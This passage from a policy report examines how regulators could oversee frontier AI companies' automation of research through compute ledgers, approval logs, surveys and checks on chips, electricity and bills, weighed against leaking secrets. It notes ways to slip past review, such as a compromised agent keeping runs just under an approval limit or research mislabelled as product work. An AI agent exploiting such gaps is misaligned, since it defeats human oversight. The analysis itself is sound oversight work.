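| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | 3.5-fold | 6.6 months | 2.1 months |
| Epoch AI | 10-fold | 3.6 months | 1.2 months |
| MIRI | 60-fold | 2 months | 0.7 months |

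The faster the field moves, the less time a rival saves by learning any one trick, because the rival would soon have made an equal gain anyway. A rival that mostly follows others may be closer to the bottom row than the top.

The calculation leaves out several things that would make the gain smaller. The rival may already know the trick or have a substitute for it. It can't benefit until it trains another model, which Epoch AI suggests might take three months. It could also get the same benefit by using 25% more compute. RAND estimates that frontier training compute grows about fivefold a year, and that better algorithms contribute roughly another threefold. At that combined rate, a 20% saving is worth about one month of progress.

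How much a rival gains from an algorithmic secret can also depend on how much compute it has. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of the efficiency gains it studied, on a logarithmic scale, to changes whose effect depends on how much compute a developer uses. A technique that cuts compute use by 20% in a very large training run may save much less in a small one.

Other omissions make the gain larger. An inspector's file could contain many tricks, and the time they save adds up if they work independently. Five 20% savings would cut the compute needed to about a third, which is worth 12.9 months at RAND's rate and 5.8 at Ho's. Real gaps between companies can be larger. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 used around a fifth of the training compute of xAI's Grok 4, released a month earlier, and performed about as well. If know-how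 explained the whole difference, it would be worth more than eight months in total, even at Ho's faster rate.

The sum also counts each trick as a single gain, but a scaffold that speeds up research, or a list of failures that keeps a team from repeating them, would keep producing gains for as long as it stayed useful.

Secrets alone don't decide who leads. Mertens and colleagues found that compute explains 80–90% of performance at the frontier, while company-specific effects explain 14–18% of the differences across all the models they studied. Secrets mattered more for small, efficient models. Their data stops in March 2025 and their main results rely on a single test, so the study may miss know-how that matters for today's agents.

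### When others bear the loss

If another American company learned the 13%, the owner might lose customers, but customers might get a cheaper product. Unlike that commercial loss, a security loss harms people outside the company, and the owner's estimate of the damage won't include that harm.

Know-how may be especially useful to a hostile state that struggles to buy chips, because it can partly make up for the shortage. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point to DeepSeek, which competed with leading American models on several tests while using far less compute, in part because of better algorithms. The lead at stake is short. In May 2026, Amodei said that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Ten weeks later, the Chinese company Moonshot released a model that rivalled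 the best American ones on key tests, although those tests did not measure the cyber capabilities Amodei was describing.

Epoch AI found that the best open models, many of them Chinese, had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. With a gap that short, even a trick worth 1.2 months matters, but it would not close 30% of the gap if a lack of chips causes most of it.

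A leak that helps every developer equally might do harm even if it leaves the owner's market position unchanged. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that as training becomes more efficient, governments must keep lowering any limit based on compute, and that developers could eventually train dangerous models on small clusters nobody monitors. Under a compute cap, publishing a method that uses 20% less compute would let every developer do more research with the same allowance, and governments would have less time to prepare.

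Scaffolds may also deserve more protection than their commercial value suggests. RAND notes that scaffolds, prompting methods and cheap forms of extra training could let a small team get more out of a model that anyone can download. A scaffold that made such a model better at cyberattacks could do a lot of damage even if its owner lost no customers. RAND takes no side on whether wider access to techniques that make AI cheaper or better in general does more harm than good, and calls the question highly contested.

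### Secrets that get out anyway

People who want more disclosure can reply that rivals already learn much of this without a regulator. Researchers change jobs and talk to each other, and companies use public information to work out what their competitors did. According to Epoch AI, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release.

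A recent court case shows how little an employer can do about know-how that leaves with its staff. Elon Musk's xAI sued OpenAI in September 2025, claiming that former employees had taken confidential information to their new jobs there. The complaint concerned eight people. Engadget's *xAI's trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI has been dismissed* reports that xAI accused two of them of stealing source code while in contact with an OpenAI recruiter, but did not allege that the recruiter told them to. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case in February 2026, writing, "Notably absent are allegations about the conduct of OpenAI itself" (quoted in Reuters' *US judge dismisses xAI trade-secrets lawsuit against rival OpenAI for now*, 2026).

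xAI tried again in March with an amended complaint, and Lin dismissed that in June without allowing another attempt. She held that asking a new hire about past work is not the same as encouraging theft, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). The litigator Sarah Tishler, quoted in Beck Reed Riden's *Sarah Tishler quoted in Ars Technica article about xAI v OpenAI lawsuit*, explained that xAI had to show OpenAI "actually received and used" the secrets.

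The decision doesn't rule out that secrets moved between the companies. xAI had separately sued one of the engineers, Xuechen Li, alleging that he had admitted taking some. But an owner may have a case against a former employee without having one against the person's new employer. The owner could face the same difficulty if a regulator's inspector later joined a rival.

Toner, a former OpenAI board member, also gave the Senate committee examples of outright theft. In 2023 an attacker got into OpenAI's internal messages and took information about how the company develops its technology. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google employee, of taking confidential files, many of them about Google's AI chips. That spring, hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American developers.

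Rivals can also learn from a model's answers without breaking in. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on the output of a better one. Anthropic said publicly that three Chinese companies had used more than 24,000 accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with its models. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can reduce the compute a follower needs several-fold, a much bigger saving than the 20% trick. Toner cautioned that distillation was probably not the main reason Chinese companies keep up, and that their researchers are innovative.

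Toner argued that spies can already reach these secrets inside companies, so a regulator weighing disclosure rules should count only the risk that its own copy adds. She also said that the information of most public interest, including data on how far AI has automated a company's research, overlaps little with the company's trade secrets.

The reply is weaker when the regulator asks for detailed records. Distillation doesn't give a rival the list of failed experiments, and a researcher who changes jobs takes mainly what they worked on and can remember. RAND's stronger security levels divide research into compartments so that no single insider can collect a complete set of secrets. An inspector with access to every team's logs would have that complete set, while one who read the logs of a single experiment would know about as much as one departing member of the team.

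## What compute, autonomy and approval records show, and what they give away

A company may want to keep a record secret even if it contains no algorithmic know-how. For example, a rival could use a developer's monthly compute allocation to estimate how many chips the developer has and perhaps when its next model will arrive, although the allocation doesn't reveal data mixes, training recipes or agent scaffolds.

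Chan and colleagues proposed 14 metrics for tracking the automation of AI research and its effects, and rated how sensitive each would be. The table covers the seven closest to the coarse records an inspector might request, plus approval logs, which they did not rate. The ratings are judgments, each with a sentence or two of reasoning. Chan and colleagues did not try to measure how much a disclosure would harm a company.

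| Record | How the company would produce it | What an inspector could learn | What a rival could learn | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute allocation | Label the jobs on its chips and add up the hours | Whether compute is moving to internal agents | Total resources and research productivity | High |
| AI's part in major decisions | Survey the people who make them | Whether AI shapes choices such as starting a large run | Strategy and how the company decides | High |
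| Permission list | Write down the rules it already applies to agents | What agents may do without review | Security practices and weak points | Moderate to high |
| Headcount and performance | Compile staff records | Whether fewer people do the research | Pay, team sizes and research goals | Moderate to high |
| Compute as a share of research spending | Calculate it from the accounts | Whether money is moving from people to machines | The basic structure of the budget | Moderate |
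| Staff time | Run time-tracking software | Whether researchers now mostly direct and check AI | Working methods, and priorities if the categories are narrow | Low to moderate |
| Staff opinions | Send out a questionnaire | How useful researchers find AI | Very little | Low |
| Approval log | Export it from the sign-off system | Which acts a person authorised | Timing and size of large runs | Not rated |

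The two kinds of survey have opposite ratings because they ask for different information. A researcher reveals little by reporting how many hours AI saved her last week, but if she describes how AI contributed to the decision to start a large training run, a rival could learn what the company is planning.

### Compute allocation

Frontier developers probably already track their compute closely, because they need to control costs and book chips months ahead for large runs. Labelling compute by purpose is harder, but *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how a company could do it.

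The company would log every job with its owner, the type of chip and the time. For research jobs, it would also record the code and data used and any agent that started the job. It would then convert hours on different chips into a common unit. It would use both AI and people to separate the jobs that could make models more capable from those that could not. It would also estimate how much compute sat idle.

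Dean and Larsen suggest publishing the totals every two weeks, after an outside auditor checks them. In their example, 64% of compute goes to capabilities research and 19% to serving customers. Another 2% serves customers but produces material that the company later trains on. The remaining 15% is idle or goes to other research and misuse monitoring.

Those totals are coarse, but the database behind them names datasets and programs and, for many agent sessions, includes a full transcript. The company could publish the totals without releasing the database, but the auditor would need access to it. Each disclosure would also describe perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects from outside the capabilities category, which could reveal some of the company's research plans to rivals.

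An inspector would want the totals because compute can explain changes that look like the work of AI. METR estimated that AI caused 80% of the past year's acceleration in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that the true share is below half, because a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more compute as well. One version of the argument uses this model:

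progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Labour here includes work by people and AI. Doubling labour while compute stays the same makes progress about 1.46 times as fast, and doubling both makes it twice as fast. Tadepalli says the conclusion doesn't depend on this equation, but testing it at any company requires knowing how much its research compute grew.

A rival could use the same totals to compare itself with the company. If two developers released equally good models and one had used half as much research compute, the other would learn that better methods exist and whose staff to recruit. Chan and colleagues note that in 2024 many frontier developers stopped disclosing how much compute they used for the main stage of training, although the EU AI Act requires some disclosure.

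### Permissions, approvals and major decisions

A permission list states what agents may do and how much human review each action needs. It might cover changing the code that runs the company's products, starting training runs, deploying models and accessing sensitive data. Any company that uses agents for research already has to make these choices, so the main work is collecting them from different teams and keeping the list up to date.

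The list shows an inspector how much autonomy the company allows its agents, but not how much they use. An agent with permission to start large runs may never have started one. Staff might also grant exceptions so freely that the written limits rarely apply.

These details are more worrying in the hands of a hacker than a competitor. At the invented developer, agents may launch runs of under 500 chip-hours without review. An attacker who knew this and took control of an agent could avoid review by keeping each run just below the limit. The company could instead publish "agents may start small experiments without review", which Chan and colleagues' reasoning suggests would be less sensitive. An inspector would still need the number to check whether the company kept to its limit.

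An approval log records whether each run was approved individually or went ahead under standing permission. Suppose a developer's agents launched 212 runs in October, and people individually approved nine of them. The other 203, or 96%, went ahead under standing permission. An inspector can see from these counts that individual approval was rare, without learning what any of the runs tested.

Unusual entries in the approval log put the company at risk. A rival who saw an approval for a run a thousand times larger than the rest would guess that a new flagship model was in training. The rival could also use the names in the log to decide whom to recruit or deceive. The company could replace names with job titles, provided the inspector could still confirm that each person had the authority to approve the run.

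Neither record shows whether the person who approved a run was following an AI's advice. For that, Chan and colleagues propose a survey about high-stakes decisions, such as launching a training run, dividing compute among teams or releasing a model. The people involved would say whether AI had:

- suggested the options
- supplied analysis
- drafted the documents
- made a recommendation that they adopted without much change
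- raised a risk that altered the decision

They would also rate how crucial the AI's contribution was and describe how they oversaw it. The company could add these questions to its existing sign-off form, so that people would answer while they still remembered the decision clearly.

The survey is the most useful of the coarse records for a rule requiring human direction, because it could separate a manager who designed a run from one who accepted an agent's proposal unchanged. But the answers are subjective, and staff may have reason to play down the AI's role. The answers would also reveal how the company sets its strategy, so the survey gets a high rating for how much it gives away.

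### Spending, headcount and staff time

If AI takes over research, a developer should spend relatively more on compute and relatively less on people. Chan and colleagues define the "capital share" as:

compute costs for research and development ÷ total research and development spending × 100

Suppose a developer spends $600 million on research compute, $300 million on staff and $100 million on everything else. Its capital share is 60%. The next year it raises compute spending by $500 million and keeps other spending the same, so the share rises to 73%. The share would be the same whether the extra money paid for thousands of agents or one larger training run. A rise in chip prices could also push it up. An inspector would need the compute allocation to tell these cases apart, so the capital share, though less sensitive, doesn't fully replace the allocation record.

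A rival learns nothing about methods from the capital share. But if the company also publishes its total research spending, anyone can multiply the two to get its compute budget in dollars.

Companies can easily report headcount, but changes in it are hard to interpret. Headcount might fall because AI is taking over tasks or because funding ran short. It could even rise until automation is complete, since AI may make people more valuable in the tasks that still need them. Chan and colleagues would therefore also look at differences in performance among researchers, since a widening gap could mean that some are getting far more out of AI than others. Measuring performance through salaries, personal goals or individual compute budgets requires far more sensitive records than headcount does. Outsiders can already find much of the basic headcount on LinkedIn, but not which researchers the company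 trusts with the most compute.

Records of how staff spend their time may give an inspector the most evidence with the least exposure of sensitive information. Suppose that over a year, the share of time researchers at the invented developer spend writing code and running experiments falls from 60% to 25%, while the share they spend directing and reviewing AI rises from 15% to 50%. Chan and colleagues would count a shift like that as strong evidence of automation, and they rate these records as only low to moderate in sensitivity.

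The software might use AI to classify whatever is on a researcher's screen, which raises privacy concerns. The screen may also show company secrets, so the raw data would have to stay inside the company. The software would also miss work done away from the screen, such as solving a problem on the walk home.

Opinion surveys avoid most of these difficulties but give weaker evidence. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report argued that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily automate its entry-level researchers' jobs. Most of the company's autonomy tests had become too easy for the model, so the argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. In a review that May, METR (2026) concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. It cited the small sample, the wording and detail of the questions,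 and its own earlier research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such surveys.

### One ledger, two readers

An invented ledger shows how an inspector and a rival could use the same record. Suppose the developer divides its compute like this over two quarters:

| Use of compute | First quarter | Second quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 40% | 35% |
| Experiments | 25% | 20% |
| Internal agents | 10% | 25% |
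| Customers | 25% | 20% |
| **Internal agents ÷ customers** | **0.4** | **1.25** |

An inspector would look at the last line first. A growing company uses more compute for everything, so an increase in agent use may, by itself, only reflect that growth. Chan and colleagues suggest comparing internal use with customer use to separate automation from growth. Here the ratio has roughly tripled, so the inspector has good reason to ask what the agents are doing.

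Growth in an AI company's use of agents might not come from AI research. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that median use of its coding agent in the research department was 56 times higher in June 2026 than in November 2025, but use also rose 32-fold in customer support and 13-fold in the legal department. Unless usage records separate departments, they combine the work of an agent drafting contracts with that of an agent redesigning a training run.

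The inspector also needs to know how much compute the developer had in total, because the same percentages can result from different changes in the amounts. If the total stayed the same, the developer cut the compute it gave to customers and experiments by a fifth. If the total grew by 25%, customers and experiments received as much as before, training received about 9% more, and internal agents received just over three times as much. An inspector could not enforce a cap on agent compute using percentages alone.

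The choice of categories also affects what an inspector can learn. Dean and Larsen's example groups training, experiments and internal agents together if their purpose is to improve capabilities. If all three lines qualify, the invented developer's research share would rise only from 75% to 80%. An inspector could use that figure to check a cap on total research, but could easily miss that the agents' share had more than doubled.

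A rival would read the ledger for competitive advantage. The fall in training compute might mean that a large run has finished and a new model is in testing. The rise in compute for internal agents suggests that the developer's agents are good enough to justify giving them a quarter of its chips, which might persuade the rival to give its own agents more. If customers are getting less compute, some may be facing delays, and the rival's sales staff could offer them spare capacity. A rival with a good estimate of the developer's total compute could convert every percentage into chip-hours.

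These guesses could be wrong for the same reasons as the inspector's. If total compute grew by 25%, customers lost no compute and the sales campaign would fail. Publishing percentages without a total limits the rival more than the inspector, because only the inspector can ask the company for an explanation.

### Ratios, bands, delay and totals

The developer could disclose less by reporting only the ratio of internal agents to customers. The rival would no longer see that training had fallen, so it would have less reason to expect a new model. But the ratio can mislead an inspector about whether the agents' share has grown. It would also have reached 1.25 if agents had stayed at 10% and customers had fallen to 8%, and it would have stayed at 0.4 if agents had doubled to 20% and customers to 50%.

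An index of agent compute would avoid that problem. The developer would set its first-quarter agent compute at 100 and report later quarters relative to it. If total compute grew by 25%, the second quarter's figure would be 313. An inspector could use the index to enforce a limit on growth, though not a cap in chip-hours. The rival would learn how fast agent use was growing but not how large it was.

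Reporting in broad bands hides small changes. Suppose the developer reports each line as under 15%, from 15% to just under 30%, from 30% to just under 45%, or 45% or more. Training, experiments and customers would stay in the same bands in both quarters, while internal agents would move from the lowest band to the next. The inspector would see that important change, but the smaller changes would stay hidden from the rival.

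That works well only because the change happened to cross a boundary. An increase from 16% to 29% would be almost as large but would not show up. A developer that knew the boundaries could keep its agents at 14%. Bands also make ratios very imprecise. In the first quarter, the ratio of agents to customers could be anything from zero to just under 1, and in the second, anything from just over 0.5 to just under 2. The ranges overlap, so an inspector could not prove that the ratio had risen.

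Delaying the record makes it less useful to a rival without removing any detail. If the developer waited six months after each quarter to share the record, a rival would usually learn about a finished training run too late to gain much. That delay wouldn't always be long enough. GPT-4, for example, came out about seven months after its training ended.

The same delay would badly weaken a warning system. If the developer started moving compute to agents on the first day of the second quarter, an inspector relying on the published figures would not find out for nine months. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days could have started and ended three times by then. Chan and colleagues point out that many of the metrics already lag, because they measure automation only after it has happened.

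Industry-wide totals reveal the least about individual companies. If five developers of equal size start with the same allocation and only the invented one changes, the average share for internal agents rises from 10% to 13%, the average share for customers falls from 25% to 24%, and the ratio of internal to customer share rises from 0.4 to 0.54. A legislator could see that the industry was changing, but an inspector could not tell which company was responsible, or whether one company had changed a lot or all five a little.

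Each participant can also subtract its own figures from the total. In a group of five, a participant would learn that the other four companies' average had risen from 10% to 13.75%. In a group of two, it would learn the other company's exact figure. Few companies develop frontier AI, so totals may protect them less than they would in a larger industry.

Detection suffers much less if the regulator promptly receives exact figures and only the public version is coarse or late. Chan and colleagues list compute allocation, capital share and AI's part in major decisions among the promising candidates for such confidential reporting. But outside researchers would lose most of their chance to notice a problem that the regulator had missed.

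### What Anthropic and OpenAI published unasked

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published data about their own automation. In September, Anthropic reported how much of its research AI performs, how well it oversees its agents and how it divides its compute. 박정환's Korean summary, *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026), gives the figures. Eleven days earlier, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) described how its researchers use agents. The table includes the main results and some that Anthropic published in June.

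| Company | Figure | Period | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase | May 2026 | Traced the origin of each line |
| Anthropic | Engineers added 8 times as much code per day as in 2024 | Second quarter of 2026 | Counted lines |
| Anthropic | Claude at least collaborated on over 90% of AI research and development, led 26% and did none with full autonomy | August 2026 | Claude models graded the work |
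| Anthropic | Safety research used 6% of research compute | 13–20 July 2026 | Classified compute by purpose |
| OpenAI | Agents worked 3.1 workdays for every human workday | Mid-August 2026 | Compared agent running time with 8-hour workdays |
| OpenAI | The median researcher used over $600 of agent computing a day, and the 90th percentile over $7,000 | Mid-August 2026 | Priced usage at what outside customers pay |
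| OpenAI | Over half of successful tasks of 4–8 hours needed human intervention | Previous six months | An AI classifier judged the sessions |

Anthropic said the eightfold rise in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because the figure measures the quantity of code and not its quality. OpenAI reported that experiments per active researcher reached a record in August, but noted that its available compute had also grown significantly since 2025.

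Some of the results depend heavily on method. Claude's 64% success rate at picking the next research step came from 129 moments that Anthropic chose because the researcher went off course. In another 127 moments, where the researcher's next step was strong, Claude's suggestion was better only about 20% of the time.

A survey result can be even harder to use. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams, and the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with the model Mythos Preview as they would without AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower, and estimated that doubling overall AI progress would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger than the one it observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this, and guesses that progress would double if researchers worked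 about five times as fast. People who accept the survey answer could therefore still disagree about whether AI progress at Anthropic had nearly doubled or barely changed.

About 30,000 agents were active at once on Anthropic's most heavily used internal platform, according to 박정환. Automated monitors covered all agent activity and blocked 0.002% of actions, while people reviewed about 50 cases a week. An inspector could conclude from these figures that hardly any agent actions receive human review, but a rival would learn nothing from them about how to train a model.

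OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by type of research work, using six categories from Epoch AI that run from deciding what to study to communicating the results. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the output. That fits OpenAI's statement that people still set research priorities, but the amount of text is a poor guide to who sets them, because an agent can propose a new research direction in one sentence and then write thousands of lines of code to test it.

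Percentages also need clear definitions. Anthropic's compute figures included a second number, 12%, which 박정환 describes as the share of AI-directed research compute that went to safety. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reported the same figure as AI's share of all research compute. An inspector who relied on the EconoTimes report would get a very different picture of how far automation had gone.

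Outsiders have already started to make estimates from these numbers. The investor Tunguz used OpenAI's figure of $7,000 a day to estimate that a top researcher uses about $2.5 million of compute a year. That assumes the agents work every day of the year, since 250 working days would give $1.75 million. A rival could make a similar estimate from the figure of 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agent work per person per working day. If LinkedIn showed that a research organisation had 1,000 people, the rival could estimate 24,800 agent-hours per working day, equal to just over 1,000 agents running around the clock.

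OpenAI's figures on a security restriction can be used to estimate how it divided chips between models, although it gave no number of chips. On 7 August, the company limited its Astra model to more secure research environments after early signs that it might have critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI analysed the effect on reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards. Over the next week, the chips assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while those assigned to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the fall. For all three percentages to be true, the other models must have started with about 2.9 times as many chips as Astra (0.85 × 0.592 ÷ 0.172). Astra's share of the chips in the analysis therefore fell from about a quarter to about a tenth.

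The same figures give regulators valuable evidence about how restrictions work. OpenAI's total chip use for that work hardly changed, because researchers moved much of the work to other models. A rule that restricts only the newest model could also leave total chip use almost unchanged.

These disclosures suggest that companies will publish part of even the most sensitive record when they can choose the form. Most of the figures are shares, medians or growth rates, and an inspector could not enforce a cap on agent compute with them. OpenAI has said that it and other companies should have to track publicly how close they are to AI that improves itself, but it has also stressed the need to protect proprietary information. Anthropic was more guarded when an outsider, METR, chose what to examine. It redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

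## Where these records mislead, and how to check them

A coarse record can mislead an inspector even if everyone who filled it in was honest. Suppose an agent at the hypothetical developer spends a night improving the coding tool the company sells. The company's own agents use the same tool for research, so an employee could reasonably file the job as either product work or AI research. A company close to a legal limit on research would have reason to choose "product" every time. Chan and colleagues warn that companies might understate automation because they fear government intervention, and that outsiders would struggle to verify figures the companies collect themselves.

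The table lists six likely failures, with a sign of each and the check that would expose the fewest secrets.

| What goes wrong | Sign of trouble | Least revealing check |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' research appears as product work or data generation | "Product" compute grows faster than customer use | Billing totals, then a list of where jobs saved their output |
| People approve requests without reading them | Almost no refusals | Refusal and fault rates; a short interview |
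| Efficiency gains let agents do more research on the same compute | More runs per chip-hour | Counts of completed runs |
| Work moves to another site or supplier | More chips bought than reported; unexplained invoices | Chip counts, electricity and supplier bills |
| Figures arrive after the event | Permissions or models change long before the figures do | Prompt notice of a few specified events |
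| AI takes over the last human task | Shorter pauses between runs | Start and end times of runs |

### How the figures go wrong

A large developer must sort many jobs into categories, and some fit two, such as customer work whose output the developer later trains on. An inspector can detect such jobs without reading their output, because a list of where each job saved its output would show "product" jobs writing to the company's store of training data. The developer can also change its definitions. If it moves model testing from "experiments" to "product" in July, its research share falls even though the work is the same. The inspector can ask the developer to recalculate June's figures under the new definition.

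An approval log doesn't show whether anyone read the plan. If managers received 400 requests from agents last month and refused none, either the requests were all good or the managers weren't paying attention. Faults found later can help show which explanation is right. Chan and colleagues propose tracking defects in AI-generated work by how much human review it received. If 8% of reviewed changes are faulty, and so are 8% of similar unreviewed changes, the review is achieving very little.

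The company could also put an obviously flawed request in the queue and see whether anyone stops it. Chan and colleagues suggest a similar test of oversight, in which a company instructs an AI system to sabotage research in a controlled setting and measures how often it gets caught. The inspector would need only that rate.

Efficiency gains can make a compute record misleading even when every entry is correct. If the average experiment drops from 400 chip-hours to 100, agents can run four times as many without changing the total. A count of experiments would show the increase, although a company could hide it by bundling many experiments into one job. Dated test scores are a second check, but they don't show whether agents were responsible.

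Late figures are a problem even for expert reviewers with unusual access. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covered the models the company had on 15 July. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, 113 days after 15 July.

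A regulator could get an earlier warning by requiring a company to give notice within days of a few specified events, such as a decision to let agents start larger runs without review. Tests of how well models do research tasks might give a warning before the company changes anything. But Chan and colleagues caution that such tests are an imprecise guide to how much work a company will automate.

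The last failure in the table comes from bottlenecks. Suppose a research project used to take people 100 hours. AI now does 95 hours' worth of that work 100 times as fast, but a person still needs five hours to choose the next question. The project takes 5.95 hours, about 17 times as fast as before. If AI then takes over the choice of question at the same speed, the project takes one hour. AI's share of the original work has risen only from 95% to 100%, but research has become about six times as fast.

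Chan and colleagues warn that automating a final bottleneck could change their metrics only slightly. The times in the ledger might show the change more clearly. If agents usually waited five hours between experiments and now wait three minutes, a person has probably stopped making the decision in between. The inspector could confirm this by asking the researcher who used to make that decision.

### Counting chips, electricity and bills

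A company's declaration helps an inspector even if it is false, because she can look for a number that doesn't fit instead of searching the whole company for forbidden research. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) recommends building agreements around declarations for this reason.

Their report, from the University of Oxford, concerns agreements between states, as does *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues. Baker and colleagues say inspectors must check both that the declared uses of compute were what the developer said they were and that nobody used undeclared compute, whether in known or hidden data centres. A regulator overseeing a company in its own country has an easier job than a state inspecting a rival, because it can demand invoices and send someone into the building.

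Chips are a good starting point because they are physical objects. Harack and colleagues note that counting all advanced AI hardware is comparatively easy, whereas listing everyone who knows a particular fact is extremely difficult. An inspector can also walk past a rack of AI chips without learning anything sensitive.

Suppose the hypothetical developer owns 100,000 chips, which provide 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. Its ledger lists jobs that used 64 million chip-hours and records the other 8 million as idle. These add up to 72 million, so checking the ledger against the chip count alone would reveal no problem.

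Electricity use provides a second check, because a busy chip draws more power than an idle one. If a chip and its cooling use 1.2 kilowatt-hours in a busy hour and 0.3 in an idle one, the ledger implies 79.2 million kilowatt-hours for the month. The meter reads 84.6 million. The extra 5.4 million is what it would take to keep 6 million of the supposedly idle chip-hours busy:

hidden chip-hours = (metered use − expected use) ÷ (busy use − idle use) = 5.4 million ÷ 0.9 = 6 million

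That isn't proof, because the meter is only 7% above the expected figure. Hot weather, or jobs that work the chips unusually hard, could cause a difference that large. Baker and colleagues list predicting how much power a given AI job should use among the problems that still need research.

Regulators can also use billing totals to check how much computing a developer says it spent serving customers. Suppose it reports 20 million chip-hours, and its bills cover 9 trillion tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write. If one chip can process 600,000 tokens an hour, serving those customers should have taken 15 million chip-hours. Free users and wasted capacity might explain the other 5 million, or the company might have recorded research as customer use. A rival who saw the bills could learn something about demand for the product, but not how to build it.

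A developer's ledger could also be accurate for its own data centres but leave out work done elsewhere. The developer might rent chips from a cloud company or pay a contractor to run the experiments and send back the results. At $3 a chip-hour, a $30 million invoice for "data services" could have paid for 10 million chip-hours, so the inspector should ask what the developer bought. Chip sellers' delivery records can reveal hardware that the developer never declared. Neither invoices nor delivery records would reveal a contractor that accepted free use of a model instead of money.

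Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that developers will be able to spread a large training run over several data centres with little loss of efficiency. If they are right, inspectors would have to count the chips at small sites as well as large ones.

Even good totals will miss small experiments. A 1% error in the developer's monthly figure is 720,000 chip-hours, enough for about 1,700 experiments the size of the overnight test in the invented ledger. Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to projects that use thousands of chips for months. Totals are therefore much better for ruling out a secret flagship model than for ruling out a few weeks of forbidden research by agents.

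In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya expects that totals, such as the compute used to train a model or the split between training and use, would not be enough to prevent secret AI development, and he wants inspectors to have evidence about individual jobs. His proposal, a draft for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), assumes that the inspector and the developer are rival governments with the best hackers in the world, so a domestic regulator may not need all of it. But his objection applies to any rule that depends on what a job was for, because inspectors can't learn that from chip counts or electricity bills.

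### Asking people

Staff can explain what a job was for, and an inspector can ask them about it without drawing out much technical detail. For example, the inspector could ask a researcher, "Did you choose what this agent would study, or did you find out afterwards?" The answer bears directly on whether a person directed the research, and the researcher can give it without mentioning the share of mathematics in the training data.

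According to Harack and colleagues, an interview is useful only if the person knows something relevant and wants to reveal it. An organisation with a serious violation to hide can keep it from most staff and make sure those who know are loyal. They think interviews could still provide fairly high certainty when the stakes are low, since few organisations would take these steps to hide a minor breach.

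Whistleblowers can come forward without an inspector choosing them. If 40 people know about a violation and each independently has a 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87%. If only five people know, it falls to 23%. Real employees influence each other, so the true figures could be higher or lower. Automated research could weaken this check in the cases that matter most, because agents can do work that once required a whole team, which may leave fewer people who know about a violation.

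Harack and colleagues describe a scheme that would disclose very little. People in a position to learn of a violation would regularly visit a neutral place and each give a single yes-or-no answer. The organisers would combine the answers before reporting them, to protect the individuals and their employer's secrets. An employer could still intimidate people or hide a violation from everyone in the scheme. Frontier developers fall between the relatively open settings where Harack and colleagues think whistleblowing can work and the secret government projects where they think it cannot.

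Baker and colleagues describe six largely separate layers of verification: interviews, whistleblower programmes, security features inside chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, sensors that measure things such as power use, and national intelligence work. They consider the layers that depend on people the most ready to use. Developers could probably get around the technical layers until much more research is done on them.

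### Putting checks together

Comparing records is the easiest way to combine evidence, since the inspector already has them and the company doesn't have to disclose anything more. If the approval log lists 212 runs and the compute ledger lists 240, someone should explain the other 28. If researchers' time records show that they spend half their day directing AI, up from before, but the ledger shows no increase in agent compute, either the agents have become more efficient or some of their work is missing from the ledger. Chan and colleagues would worry about a company where AI was playing a larger part in major decisions while defects in AI-generated work were rising, a combination more alarming than either trend alone.

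Harack and colleagues show how two imperfect checks can add up to a strong one. If a cheat has a 20% chance of beating one check and a 5% chance of beating another, the chance of beating both is:

0.20 × 0.05 = 0.01, or 1%

That holds only if the checks are independent. Suppose both rely on the same job labels, and anyone who can beat the harder check can also beat the easier one. The chance of escaping is then still 5%, the same as with the harder check alone. An approval log and a compute ledger may both come from a database that one administrator can edit. The power company's electricity meter is much more independent of either, and so is a conversation with a researcher.

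Each extra check may also expose more about the developer. Someone with the chip count, the electricity readings and the customer bills could estimate how efficiently the developer runs its models, which no single one of these would reveal. To limit this exposure, an inspector could start with totals and comparisons, ask staff about any discrepancies, and examine detailed records only for those that remain unexplained.

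### Reading a random sample

Detailed records are less of a threat to secrecy if the inspector reads only a few of them. The formula for comprehension audits works here too. With 1% of logged agent sessions in breach and a random sample of 300, the chance of finding at least one violation is:

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

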